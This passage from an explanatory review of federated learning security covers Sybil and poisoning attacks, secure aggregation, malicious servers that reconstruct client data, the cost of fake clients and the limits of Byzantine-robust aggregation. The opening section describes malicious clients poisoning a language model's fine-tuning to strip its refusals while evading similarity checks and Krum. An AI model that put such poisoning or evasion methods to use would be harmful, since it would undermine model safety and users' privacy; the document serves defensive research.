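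Honest clients that hold no refusals may even help the attacker. Ye and colleagues argue that training on ordinary requests and training on harmful ones have much the same objective, which is to answer directly and in detail. An honest client with only 3s has little effect on how a digit classifier treats 1s, but one with only helpful answers may make a language model more willing to comply with any request. The shared objective also makes the malicious clients hard to detect. In a test with six honest and four malicious clients, the attackers' updates did not form a separate cluster when compared by similarity, and Krum gave two honest clients no weight.

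The last row of the table shows the effect of outside information. After the final round, the aggregator trained the model for another 500 steps on 1,000 examples written by a separate language model, including refusals of harmful requests. This made the model safer than it was without an attack and changed its helpfulness little. When the attacked model wrote the examples itself, it scored between 58% and 73%. Examples from an existing dataset helped much less, with scores between 13% and 44%.

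The aggregator could supply the missing coverage because it already knew how the model should respond to harmful requests. It could not do so for facts that only the clients know, such as which of their patients' growths proved to be tumours. It could also miss a narrow attack, such as one targeting questions about one company's products, unless its examples covered that subject.

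## What does an honest aggregator provide, and what does it cost?

Only an honest aggregator can be relied on to add missing examples or reject a poisoned update. Fung and colleagues assume that the server follows the protocol and that the attacker doesn't control it. Their defence also requires the server to see each client's update separately, and the full version requires it to know which updates came from the same client in earlier rounds. This access is a separate requirement from honesty, because an honest server may see only totals, and a server that sees every update may be working for the attacker. Fung and colleagues also assume that the server has no clean data of its own to test the model on.

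FoolsGold doesn't always need to link a client's updates across rounds. Fung and colleagues switched the history off in most of their experiments and compared only the current round's updates. A large federation of phones may have no history to use, since a given phone will probably take part at most once.

### What a sum hides

An aggregator that sees every update can learn a lot about the clients. In a typical model that predicts the next word, some parameters change only if the client has typed a particular word. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016) point out in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* that the server can therefore read the client's recent vocabulary from the non-zero entries of the update. They propose secure aggregation, which shows the server only the sum of the updates.

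Suppose three clients each propose changes to two parameters. A and B are Sybils and each send (3, 1), while the honest client C sends (0, 4). The sum is (6, 6). It would also be (6, 6) if A and C had sent (3, 1) and B had sent (0, 4), or if the clients had sent three different updates, (4, 0), (0, 5) and (2, 1). With the separate updates, FoolsGold would compute a cosine similarity of 1 between A and B and about 0.32 between C and either of them, but no one can calculate these similarities from the sum alone.

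To hide the first entries (3, 3 and 0), each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one of them adds and the other subtracts. All arithmetic is modulo 10, so the clients add or subtract tens until each result lies between 0 and 9. If A and B share a 7, A and C a 4, and B and C a 9, they send:

- A: 3 + 7 + 4 = 14, which becomes 4
- B: 3 − 7 + 9 = 5
- C: 0 − 4 − 9 = −13, which becomes 7

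The server adds 4, 5 and 7 to get 16, which becomes 6, the correct sum. If B had held the 0 and C the 3, and they had shared a 2 instead of a 9, the server would have received exactly the same three messages. In general, client $u$ hides its value $x_u$ by sending

$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v>u} s_{u,v} - \sum_{v<u} s_{v,u} \pmod R ,$$

where $s_{u,v}$ is the number that $u$ and $v$ share and $R$ is larger than any possible sum.

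If B's phone loses its connection before sending, its shared numbers no longer cancel. Clients therefore give one another encrypted pieces of their secrets in advance, so that a large enough group can reconstruct what B would have contributed to the masks. But the server could falsely claim that B had dropped out, collect the pieces and unmask B's message when it arrives late. To prevent this, each client adds a second mask of its own, and the others will help remove only one of B's two masks.

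Clients can generate long masks from short shared keys, so the protocol has low overhead. With 1,024 clients and about a million parameters, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection. *Flamingo* (2023) explains that masking suits federated learning because updates are long. Adding a mask is the most efficient way to encrypt a long vector, and the server only has to add up the results, as it would without masking.

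This efficiency comes from restricting the server to addition. The median, Krum and FoolsGold all need to compare updates, so Fung and colleagues have to assume that the federation doesn't use secure aggregation. Enforcing a limit on the size of updates also requires the server to see them individually. In the earlier example of model replacement, 99 clients sent +0.01 and the attacker sent −50. Under secure aggregation, the server would see only the total of −49.01. It could discard the whole round, but it couldn't identify the attacker.

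### Noise that only honest clients have to add

Differential privacy also protects clients. Each client limits its update to a fixed maximum length and adds random noise, so that the result depends very little on any one person's data. A Sybil can leave the noise out, or add it when that would help it hide.

A rough calculation shows how well it can hide. The digit classifier in the experiments of Fung and colleagues has 7,840 weights, one for each combination of 784 pixels and ten classes. Suppose two clones send the same poisoned update, of length 1, and each adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight. The squared length of the noise is about 7,840 × 0.01 = 78.4, so the cosine similarity of their updates falls from 1 to about 1/79.4, or 0.013. If the server adds up each clone's updates over $T$ rounds, the poisoned parts reinforce one another while the noise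 partly cancels, and the similarity becomes about

$$\frac{T^2}{T^2 + 78.4\,T} = \frac{T}{T+78.4}.$$

This is 0.56 after 100 rounds and 0.97 after 3,000. So when updates are noisy, the server's ability to link rounds matters a lot, and Sybils can remove it by repeatedly returning under new names.

Sybils can also attack through the noise that clients add for differential privacy. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Sybil Attacks on Differential Privacy based Federated Learning*, had compromised clients add more noise than the honest ones, which slowed training. In a stealthier version, the Sybils draw their noise with the same sign. If ten Sybils each shift a parameter by 1 in random directions, the shifts typically add up to about 3, but if they all shift it in the same direction, the total is 10. The proposed defence excludes clients whose updates come with a high prediction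 loss, but clients report their own losses, and a Sybil could presumably lie about them.

### Screening updates without seeing them

Researchers have tried to give the server some way of checking updates that stay hidden. One approach uses zero-knowledge proofs, which convince the server that a statement about a hidden value is true without revealing the value. In Bell, Gascón and colleagues (2023), in *ACORN*, each client proves that its masked update is within agreed bounds. Their comparison with other methods, for 1,000 clients with 262,144 parameters, assumes that up to 5% of clients are malicious:

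| Method | Communication per client |
|---|---|
| No protection | 705 KB |
| Secure aggregation without checks | 1,030 KB |
| ACORN-detect | 1,032 KB |
| ACORN-robust | 1,350 KB |
| RoFL, an earlier system with proofs | More than 51 MB |
| EIFFeL, another earlier system | 240 GB (extrapolated) |

ACORN's proofs add little communication, but a client with a vector of 250,000 entries needs up to 80 seconds of computation on a laptop. ACORN-detect stops the round when it finds an invalid update, so a Sybil that cheated every time could prevent training. ACORN-robust instead identifies the cheating clients and removes their updates, but its communication rises to 14 MB per client if it must tolerate a third of clients being malicious. Bell and colleagues prove ACORN-robust secure only for a server that follows the protocol.

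A separate limit on each parameter lets a Sybil change every parameter by the maximum amount at once. With 262,144 parameters and a limit of 0.01 on each, the update can reach a length of 0.01 × √262,144 = 5.12. An honest update with a few entries near 0.01 and the rest near zero would be far shorter. ACORN also supports limits on the overall length, which avoid this problem. But neither kind of limit detects an update's purpose. In the earlier federation of 1,000 honest clients, the 101 Sybils that outweighed them on one class could all have passed with updates of ordinary length.

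Encrypted robust aggregation is also meant to check the direction of updates. *SRFed* (Lu, 2026) uses functional encryption, which lets the server calculate one agreed function of the encrypted data without decrypting it. For each layer of a client's model, the server calculates the projection onto the same layer of the current shared model. It then groups clients with similar projections and discards the groups that look malicious. The parameters stay hidden, and clients jointly create the decryption key, so the system needs no outside key authority. Lu reports that SRFed is more efficient and more robust than competing methods.

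However, a projection leaves out much of an update. If a layer of the shared model is (2, 0), then client layers of (2.1, 0.1) and (2.1, −5) both have a projection of 2.1, although they are very different from each other. Every client receives the shared model, so in principle an attacker could choose changes that don't affect the projection. Lu's threat model covers label flipping and random noise, which don't exploit this.

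Secure aggregation by addition rules out similarity checks, but other systems compare encrypted updates by cosine similarity, the measure FoolsGold uses. Lu lists ShieldFL and PBFL as examples and criticises both for heavy computation and poor performance on non-IID data.

Another option is to divide the job between two servers. In LSFL, another system Lu describes, each client splits its parameters into random-looking parts, for instance 3 into 8 and −5, and sends one part to each server. The servers can then calculate a median together. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* also aims to compute a robust aggregate while keeping individual updates private. It assumes its servers may collude with malicious clients, but not with each other. This approach requires two operators who won't pool what they know, and more communication between the servers.

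Trusted hardware could allow the widest range of checks. The server would decrypt the updates only inside a protected part of a processor, run any screening rule there, including FoolsGold, and release only the new model. Clients could ask the hardware to certify which program it was running, but they would have to trust the manufacturer instead of the server's operator. *Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) warns that such hardware can leak secrets through side channels, such as the timing of its operations. Even without such a leak, the shared model may reveal some of its training data.

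### When the server creates the Sybils

All these systems defend honest clients or the model against an attacker. Boenisch and colleagues consider a server that attacks its own clients, using Sybils to try to reconstruct one client's private data even though the federation uses both secure aggregation and noise.

The server fills a round with the target client and Sybils it controls. The Sybils send zeros, so the sum that secure aggregation reveals is the target's update. An outside attacker can similarly subtract its Sybils' updates from the sum to find the honest clients' total, but the server can ensure that this total includes only one honest client's update. The protocol still correctly adds the values it receives, so the attack doesn't break the cryptography.

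The noise fails for a similar reason. If each client had to protect itself alone, it would add noise with variance $\sigma^2c^2$, where $c$ is the maximum length of an update and $\sigma$ sets the level of protection. That much noise damages the model, so in distributed differential privacy $M$ clients share the burden and each adds only

$$\frac{\sigma^2c^2}{M-1}.$$

With 100 clients, each adds noise with about a tenth of the standard deviation it would need if it were the only one adding noise. If 99 of them are Sybils and add none, the target has only its own noise, with about a tenth of the standard deviation it needs.

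The server also manipulates the model it sends out. As in the simple digit classifier, the gradient for a pixel's weight is an error signal times the pixel's brightness, and the gradient for the neuron's bias, its constant term, is the error signal alone. If these gradients are 0.24 and 0.30, dividing the first by the second gives the brightness, 0.8. With several images, the result is normally a blend of them. The server therefore uses "trap weights", which make each neuron respond to only a few images, so that it can recover more of them unmixed.

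Boenisch and colleagues tested this with 50 clients in a round, each holding 20 images. When the target was the only honest client, the server could isolate 86.7% of its images according to the paper's table, or 95% according to its text. That share fell to 40% with ten honest clients, 25% with 20, and zero with 40. The recovered images were noisy, but the same image often appeared in several neurons' gradients, and averaging the copies made it clearer.

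Fung and colleagues assume that an outsider creates new identities and that the server may try to prevent this. Here the server runs the registration, so checks that keep outsiders out don't stop it from adding identities itself. This is possible in practice, as Google researchers showed when they added 189 Sybils to the training of Gboard for a research project.

*Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) requires a public register of cryptographic keys to stop a malicious server from simulating clients. Clients sign their messages so that nobody can impersonate them. But if the server can register its own Sybils, their signatures will also be valid. The certifying authority that Douceur's analysis calls for must therefore be independent of the server. Licensing bodies could fill that role for hospitals. Independent certification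 is harder for phones when one company supplies the app, manages the accounts and runs the server.

Even a protocol that tolerates some dishonest clients depends on the server to select participants fairly. According to *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019), the masking protocol remains secure if an adversary who can watch the server controls up to a third of the devices. But the server chooses the participants, and it can exceed that limit by choosing 99 Sybils and one honest client. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Kairouz et al.) therefore lists fair client selection among the things participants must trust the server to do.

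Proofs that clients behaved honestly don't protect the target. The Sybils can train on real data, add the required noise and prove that they did both, and the server can still subtract their updates because it knows what they sent. Homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data, doesn't prevent this if the clients decrypt the total, since the Sybils are clients and can give the result to the server. Verifiable aggregation lets the server prove that it added the updates correctly, but it can also prove this for a sum over one target and 99 Sybils.

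Clients could instead decide for themselves when to take part, which would make it harder for the server to surround a target but would complicate training. They could also add enough noise to protect themselves without anyone's help, but this would make the model less accurate. Secure aggregation still protects clients from a server that follows the protocol but tries to learn about their data. In the design of Bonawitz and colleagues, an intruder who breaks into the server after the clients have exchanged keys also gains nothing from the messages the server has stored. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022) therefore goes too far in concluding from the weakness against malicious servers that secure aggregation is unnecessary.

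### Curious and malicious servers

A curious server that follows the protocol changes little about poisoning. Secure aggregation produces the same average as before, so two Sybils can still outweigh the one honest client that holds 1s, and a single client can still replace the model if nothing limits its update. Honest data on every class is still needed. The defences do change, because they must either expose the clients' updates to the curious server or accept the overhead of one of the hidden checks.

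If the server is malicious, attacks that an outsider could carry out still work, but the limits on the attacker disappear. The server can send out any model, so it needs neither Sybils nor influence on the target class. To appear to follow the rules, it can select only Sybils for a round. If ten of 1,010 clients are Sybils and each round has ten places, random selection would practically never give them all ten, but a malicious server can do so in any round. It can also leave out the only honest client that holds 1s. The federation's clients then cover every class, but the model never learns from that client's 1s. FoolsGold offers no protection, because the server runs it.

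The server doesn't have to attack often. Boenisch and colleagues assume that it does so in only a few rounds and trains a useful model in the rest. They suggest that two or three colluding employees might be enough to carry out the attack, since companies often let a few people approve a change to the code. A client that holds images of the digit 1 could notice if the model it received classified them as 7s. But subtler changes would be hard to detect, because the client receives the model only occasionally and can't compare it with what honest training on other people's data would have produced.

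## How many clients can an attacker control in practice?

A malicious server can add Sybils to its own federation at almost no cost, but an outsider has to pay for each one. Published attacks often assume an outsider who controls up to 25% of the clients, and published defences allow for up to 50%. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that nobody could realistically control such a large share of a large deployment. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% of its clients would be 250 million phones. At the paper's estimate of about $25 per cheap phone, the hardware alone would cost $6.25 billion.

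### Two attackers for a very large federation

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider only two kinds of attacker practical. One mislabels the data on its devices before training starts and never sees the shared model. The other breaks into the client software, reads the current model whenever the aggregator selects one of its devices, and writes a new malicious update each time. They reject the other combinations because an attacker who can read the model has no reason to limit itself to poisoning data, and one who can't read it has no new information for adapting its attack during training.

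They put the first attacker's share of clients at 0.1% at most and the second's at 0.01%. In a federation of a billion phones, those limits are a million phones for the first attacker and 100,000 for the second. They are informed judgements based on surveys and discussions among specialists, not counts of hacked phones.

The second limit is lower because breaking into client software is expensive. The attacker has to buy phones and remove their protections, rent hacked devices, or compromise a popular app. It then has to avoid anti-malware services and may need engineers to keep its code working as the federation's software changes. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that an attacker with these skills could make money from stolen logins or ransomware instead. An insider at the app's developer could reach a much larger share of clients, but could probably control the server as well.

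They tested both attackers against plain averaging on three datasets: FEMNIST (handwritten characters), CIFAR-10 and Purchase (shoppers' purchase records). The table gives the model's accuracy in per cent, taken from the paper's introduction.

| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison their data | 0.01% of clients send malicious updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
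| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The paper's later account of the FEMNIST experiment starts from a different baseline, 82.3%, and reports a loss of about 5 points from data poisoning and about 2 points from malicious updates. The two accounts also differ on which attack did more harm, so the exact losses are uncertain.

Each data-poisoning client trained on 20,000 mislabelled FEMNIST examples, while an honest client had about 20. More mislabelled data makes a client's update larger in magnitude and more harmful, even if the aggregator gives every client equal weight. When Shejwalkar and colleagues limited each malicious client to 100 times the average amount of data, the harm was negligible even when 10% of clients were malicious.

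### How much depends on random selection

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to random selection. The aggregator picked only 25 to 50 clients a round, so most rounds had no malicious participant. With 50 clients a round and 0.01% of clients malicious, the probability of picking at least one is

$$1 - 0.9999^{50} \approx 0.005 ,$$

or about one round in 200. But they also note that production systems may select up to 5,000 clients a round. The probability is then about 39%, and the attacker takes part in two rounds out of five. They acknowledge that larger rounds help an attacker who sends malicious updates to an aggregator that simply averages them.

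One such round can be enough, because these attackers may scale their updates without limit. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest a factor as large as $10^{20}$, which ruins the model and prevents further learning. But they measure harm by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round, so their figures for malicious updates may mostly show how far training had got before the aggregator first picked a malicious client. An operator that tests every version of the model and keeps the best would lose only the accuracy that further training would have added, but one that releases the last version could release a ruined model.

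Cao and Gong make a similar objection. A malicious client might be selected near the end of training, when there is no time to repair the model, and they argue that a security claim has to cover such cases even if they are unlikely.

Shejwalkar and colleagues' conclusion is more convincing for federations that limit the size of updates or filter them. At the practical shares, the loss was 1 point or less with norm bounding, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values proposed for each parameter and averages the rest. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients sending malicious updates, the loss was less than 5 points with norm bounding and zero with the other two.

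A larger simulation supports the same conclusion. Khan and colleagues, who include Shejwalkar, used the posts of 342,477 Stack Overflow users, selected 50 users in each of 1,500 rounds, and report that an attack had no effect on plain averaging. That made 75,000 selections in total, so more than three quarters of the users never took part. Such tests are uncommon; only 24% of the 50 papers on defences that they surveyed used a cross-device federation.

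### Small shares and rare classes

All these attacks were untargeted, so they don't test whether an attacker needs a majority of the influence on one class. By the earlier formula, $q/(1+q)$, if a class makes up less than about 0.1% of the data, an attacker who dedicates 0.1% of the clients to it can outweigh the honest clients on that class.

If FEMNIST's 62 classes were equally common, the attacker would need about 1.6% of the clients to outweigh the honest clients' influence on one class, far more than Shejwalkar and colleagues consider practical. But on the rarest classes in the network-traffic data that Fung and colleagues used, even 0.01% of the clients would outweigh the honest examples by about ten to one. A federation can therefore be safe from a general loss of accuracy while its rare classes remain vulnerable.

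### Fake clients need no hacked phones

Cao and Gong wrote their paper partly to answer Shejwalkar and colleagues. They accept that compromising genuine phones is expensive, but argue that an attacker can instead use emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone on an ordinary computer. One computer can run several emulators at once, and the attacker fully controls each one, with no anti-malware software to evade.

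They tested their attack, which drags the shared model towards a random one, against 1,000 genuine clients. With plain averaging, ten fake clients, or 1% of the number of genuine ones, reduced the model to random guessing on all three datasets. With the trimmed mean, accuracy on Purchase fell by 32% with 100 fake clients and by 49% with 250. The attack worked about as well when the aggregator selected only 1% of clients a round as when it selected all of them.

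Ten fake clients in that experiment correspond to ten million in a federation the size of Gboard. But an attacker would need far fewer against plain averaging. If the aggregator selects 5,000 phones from a billion in each of 1,000 rounds, each phone has about a 0.5% chance of taking part, so 200 fake clients would be selected about once in total, on average. Cao and Gong's attack multiplies malicious updates by a million, so one selection could be enough to wreck the model. The attacker's share of clients matters only when the aggregator limits how much each client can change the model.

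Xie and colleagues designed an attack, PoisonedFL, for fake clients that face such limits and have no genuine data. They found that the effects of earlier attacks partly cancelled out across rounds. In a test on MNIST, Cao and Gong's attack reversed the direction in which it pushed more than 35% of the model's parameters from one round to the next.

PoisonedFL instead randomly assigns each parameter a direction, up or down, before the attack starts and uses it in every round. Shifting a parameter by 0.01 in the same direction for 100 rounds moves it by 1.0 in total, while picking a new random direction each round would typically move it by only about 0.1.

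The attacker also has to find out whether a defence is filtering out its updates. It counts how many of the shared model's parameters have moved in its chosen direction over the last 50 rounds. If a defence had removed every malicious update, about half would match by chance. For a model with 10,000 parameters, the attacker would want at least about 5,117 matches, which chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. If there are fewer, the fake clients make their next updates 30% smaller so that they are less conspicuous.

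By default, Xie and colleagues used 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, and selected 10% of clients each round. They tested plain averaging and eight defences on five datasets. The model's error rate rose in all 45 combinations, by between 16 and 91 percentage points, and in 29 of them the model did about as badly as random guessing or worse. On CIFAR-10, adding fake clients equal to 5% of the number of genuine ones was enough to defeat every defence except Multi-Krum and FLAME.

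This is strong evidence that fake clients can do untargeted damage without data. But Xie and colleagues assume that the attacker can get the fake clients into the federation. In a federation of a billion clients, 5% would be 50 million fake clients.

Label flipping still requires examples to mislabel, and fake clients may be able to reconstruct some. Xie and colleagues used an existing method to reconstruct images resembling the clients' data from successive versions of the shared model. They used the first 40 rounds of training, before any attack began. A classifier trained only on the reconstructed images made errors on 9.9% of real MNIST digits and 24.7% of real Fashion-MNIST pictures. These are simple images, and a fake client would have to be selected often enough to see the early models. Still, the result suggests that a lack of genuine data may not prevent an attacker from using attacks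 that need it.

### The price of a malicious client

*Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) compares the cost of fake clients, compromised clients and a mixture of the two. In the mixture, the attacker compromises a few genuine clients, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to many fake clients. The fake clients can then compute plausible updates and alter them just enough to get past the aggregation rule.

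Their example is a federation of traffic cameras or WiFi routers. Criminals rent out networks of hacked devices, and Mozaffari and colleagues assume a price of $1 per device. They also assume that only 1% of the devices run the app that takes part in training, and that the seller doesn't know which ones. An attacker who wants $m$ malicious clients, $m'$ of them with genuine data, then pays in dollars:

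$$\text{fake: } m, \qquad \text{mixed: } \max(100m',\, m), \qquad \text{compromised: } 100m .$$

One hundred malicious clients cost $100 if all are fake, $300 if three have genuine data and $10,000 if all do. An attacker who combines both kinds saves money by installing the app on the other devices it has bought and using them as fake clients.

The next table shows how many percentage points each attacker took off the accuracy of a CIFAR-10 model that began with 1,000 genuine clients. In each case, about 10% of the clients were malicious, and the aggregator selected 25 clients a round.

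| Malicious clients | Price | Median | Trimmed mean | Multi-Krum | Norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 112 fake | $112 | 27.0 | 39.8 | 1.3 | 26.3 |
| 1 compromised, 110 fake | $111 | 42.5 | 54.2 | 35.2 | 29.4 |
| 5 compromised, 106 fake | $500 | 42.6 | 55.8 | 47.8 | 34.1 |
| 100 compromised | $10,000 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 49.3 | 37.1 |

Five compromised clients, combined with fake clients that used generated images, did nearly as much harm as 100 compromised clients, at a twentieth of the price. The generated images were essential to this result. When the fake clients used copies of the five clients' images instead, the loss under Multi-Krum was only 6.5 points.

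The fake clients in the first row used Cao and Gong's attack, which Multi-Krum easily filters out. PoisonedFL defeated Multi-Krum on the same dataset with one fake client for every five genuine ones, so genuine data may be less necessary than the table suggests. The damage also varies with the task. On FEMNIST with median aggregation, the model lost only 2.5 points when 378 fake clients made up 10% of the federation.

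These prices are rough estimates. An attacker who buys 100 devices will get one with the app on average, but has a 37% chance of getting none. Being 95% sure of getting at least one would take about 300 devices. The hundredfold difference in price between fake and compromised clients comes entirely from the assumption that 1% of devices have the app. If half of them had it, a compromised client would cost $2.

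A mixed attacker would find targeted poisoning harder. The single compromised client in the CIFAR-10 experiment had no pictures of cats, frogs or trucks, so the generator couldn't produce any. It had only one picture of an aeroplane, which the generator memorised. An attacker who wanted to mislabel a rare class would have to compromise one of the few clients that hold examples of it or find public ones.

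### Can fake clients get past the checks?

Researchers disagree about what share of clients an attacker can realistically control, largely because they make different assumptions about who can join. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that production systems already stop Sybil attacks. If an attacker could run millions of fake accounts, they write, the operator should fix its checks before deploying federated learning. This is sensible advice, but their percentages apply only to federations that already prevent the Sybil attacks Fung and colleagues describe.

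Researchers disagree about how easily an attacker could add fake clients to Gboard. Xie and colleagues say an attacker could join it using phones emulated on a laptop. Mozaffari and colleagues say nobody could inject large numbers of fake clients into Gboard or Siri, though apps built on third-party software may be vulnerable. None of these papers reports an attempt on a live system. The Google researchers who added Sybils to Gboard's training had insider access.

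An aggregator can check phones through device attestation, in which the phone's hardware or operating system certifies that the device is genuine and its software unaltered. The aggregator rejects clients without this certification. In 2021 Shejwalkar and colleagues named Android's SafetyNet among the services an attacker would have to evade. Cao and Gong don't consider whether an emulated phone could pass such a check.

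If attestation works, it should exclude emulators and phones whose owners have tampered with the software. It can't exclude a genuine phone whose owner feeds it false data, because the software on that phone is unaltered. An attacker who could otherwise send almost any update, as Fung and colleagues assume, would therefore be limited to changing the training data, as Tolpegin and colleagues assume. The attacker could still run many clients, but would need a separate phone for each one if the aggregator also allowed only one identity per phone.

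At $25 a phone, the cost of controlling a given share of clients depends on the size of the federation. Shejwalkar and colleagues apply the same limit of 0.1% to federations of a thousand clients and of ten billion, but 0.1% of a thousand clients is one phone. An attacker would need 1,112 phones, costing about $28,000, to make up 10% of a federation with 10,000 honest clients. Outweighing the honest clients on a class that makes up 2% of the data would take 201 phones, or about $5,000. The same attack on a federation of a billion phones would cost about $500 million. These figures leave out the labour of running the phones, but 0.1% still seems a plausible ceiling only for very large federations.

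### Federations of institutions

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider malicious updates impractical in federations of banks or hospitals, because the members are bound by contract and professionals maintain their software. An outsider would have to stay inside a member's systems throughout training, which is harder than breaking in once to steal data. Members that colluded would risk breach of contract, and one that hacked another could face criminal charges.

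An attacker could instead pose as a large number of customers or patients and supply false records to an honest institution. Shejwalkar and colleagues found untargeted data poisoning completely ineffective in this setting, even against plain averaging. Xie and colleagues agree that verifying members makes it hard to add fake institutions, and they leave a realistic threat model for such federations to future work.

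Percentages can mislead when a federation has few clients. One hostile client is 1% of a federation of 100, 10% of a federation of 10, and 50% of a federation of two.

The table below summarizes these estimates. The figures for the smaller app are based on the $25 phone price, and the entries for federations without effective checks assume that nothing else limits the number of accounts.

| Deployment | Who can join | Cost of one malicious identity | Plausible malicious share |
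|---|---|---|---|
| App with about a billion users and effective device checks | Anyone with a genuine phone | About $25 for a phone, plus the cost of running it or breaking into it | Up to 0.1% with poisoned data, or 0.01% with malicious updates |
| App with about 10,000 users and effective device checks | Anyone with a genuine phone | About $25, plus the cost of running it | 10% or more, for about $28,000 |
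| App without effective device checks | Anyone, including emulated phones | A small amount of computer time | Any share, including a majority |
| Cameras or routers that criminals can rent | Anyone who controls a device and can install the app | $1 without genuine data, or about $100 with it, if 1% of devices have the app | 10% of a federation of about 1,000 clients, for $111 to $10,000 |
| Banks or hospitals | Between 2 and 100 members under contract | The cost of corrupting or breaking into a member | Usually none, but one hostile member is between 1% and 50% |

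## Why do defences that need an honest majority fail against Sybils?

Most robust aggregation rules work only if the number of Sybils is limited, and an app without effective device checks doesn't limit it. These rules come from distributed computing, where engineers call a machine Byzantine if it may send anything at all, whether because it has crashed, miscalculated or been taken over by an intruder. The owner of a data centre can reasonably assume that fewer than half of its machines are Byzantine at once, but the operator of a federation that anyone can join has no grounds for that assumption.

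### Four rules and five clients

A round has $n$ clients, of which $f$ are malicious. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses the coordinate-wise median and the trimmed mean, which both treat each parameter separately. The trimmed mean drops a chosen fraction $\beta$, below one half, of the values at each end.

Krum, which Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, compares whole updates. It gives client $i$ the score

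$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|\Delta_i - \Delta_j\|^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n-f-2$ updates nearest to $\Delta_i$, and it uses only the update with the lowest score. If the score covered all the updates, the winner would be the one closest to their average, and two attackers could exploit this. One would send an update far from all the others, and the second would send the average that results. Multi-Krum averages the $m$ updates with the lowest scores instead of keeping one. Fung and colleagues discard the $f$ highest scores, so their $m$ is $n-f$.

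Suppose five clients propose changes to two parameters and one client is malicious. With $n=5$ and $f=1$, each score covers the two nearest updates.

| Client | Update | Krum score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 3 |
| B | (2, 2) | 2 |
| C | (2, 3) | 3 |
| D | (3, 4) | 7 |
| E (malicious) | (10, −10) | 433 |

B is at squared distance 1 from both A and C, so it has the lowest score and Krum returns (2, 2). The median is also (2, 2). Multi-Krum discards E and returns the honest average, (2, 2.75). A trimmed mean that drops one value at each end gives about (2.33, 2.33), while the plain average is (3.6, 0.2).

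Suppose a second Sybil replaces D and also sends (10, −10). With $f=2$, each Krum score covers only one neighbour. The two Sybils send identical updates, so they score 0, while the honest clients score 1. Krum therefore returns the lowest-scoring update, (10, −10). The trimmed mean, still dropping one value at each end, gives about (4.67, −2). The median stays at (2, 2) until a third Sybil replaces another honest client.

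### Is the limit a third or a half?

Krum's proof requires $n > 2f+2$. Up to $f$ of a client's $n-f-2$ neighbours may be malicious, and the proof needs at least one to be honest, so $n-2f-2$ must be at least 1. With 100 clients, Krum can therefore tolerate up to 48 malicious ones. In *Brief Announcement*, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues describe the limit as asymptotically one half.

Fung and colleagues cite the Krum work for a 33% limit on Multi-Krum, but that limit doesn't follow from this bound. It may come from the version of Multi-Krum that Blanchard and colleagues analysed in 2017, which runs Krum $m$ times, removes the winner each time, and requires $n-m > 2f+2$. If $m$ equals $f$, the condition becomes $n > 3f+2$, which limits $f$ to just under a third of $n$. But Fung and colleagues score the updates once and keep $n-f$ of them. With $m = n-f$, the condition for the repeated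 version becomes $f > 2f+2$, which is never true, so that proof cannot support any limit for the rule they tested. Blanchard and colleagues left the version that scores updates only once as an open problem.

Later work puts its limit at one half. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) prove it robust whenever $n > 2f$ and $m \le n-f$. They call this the first proof, although *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) had stated a result with the same limit under a different definition of resilience. Both papers count one more neighbour in the score than the original rule. Bareilles and colleagues require $n > 3f$ only for a lower bound on the error, and they attribute this condition to their method of proof.

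They measure robustness by a coefficient $\kappa$. If $\bar\Delta_H$ is the average of the honest updates and $V_H$ is their variance around it, a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ guarantees that its output $F$ satisfies

$$\|F - \bar\Delta_H\|^2 \le \kappa\, V_H .$$

No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$. With 100 clients, that minimum is 0.125 if 10 are malicious, 0.97 if 33 are, and 24.5 if 49 are. The guarantee weakens steadily as the malicious share of clients approaches one half, with no sudden drop at one third.

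The table applies each condition to a federation with ten honest clients.

| Rule | Condition | Most Sybils allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $n > 2f$ | 9 |
| Multi-Krum, by the 2026 proof | $n > 2f$ | 9 |
| Krum | $n > 2f+2$ | 7 |
| Multi-Krum, by the 33% figure | $f \le n/3$ | 5 |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta = 0.2$ | $f \le 0.2\,n$ | 2 |
| Trimmed mean, $\beta = 0.1$ | $f \le 0.1\,n$ | 1 |

The difference between a third and a half is worth four Sybils here. An attacker who can register five accounts can probably register ten.

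### Why no rule can pass one half

The dispute between the two clinics has the same outcome with ten clients on each side. Suppose some images are 1s, and ten honest clients label them 1 while ten Sybils label them 7. In a second federation, the images are 7s, and the Sybils are the ten clients who label them 1. The aggregator receives the same twenty updates in both federations, so it will be wrong in one of them.

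An eleventh honest client breaks the tie, but only if the aggregator can assume that at most ten clients are malicious. The second federation, in which the two groups swap roles, would then contain eleven Sybils. The assumption rules this out, so the aggregator can safely choose the larger group. If the assumption is false and the Sybils are the larger group, the aggregator will choose them by the same reasoning.

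### Why differing data lowers the limit

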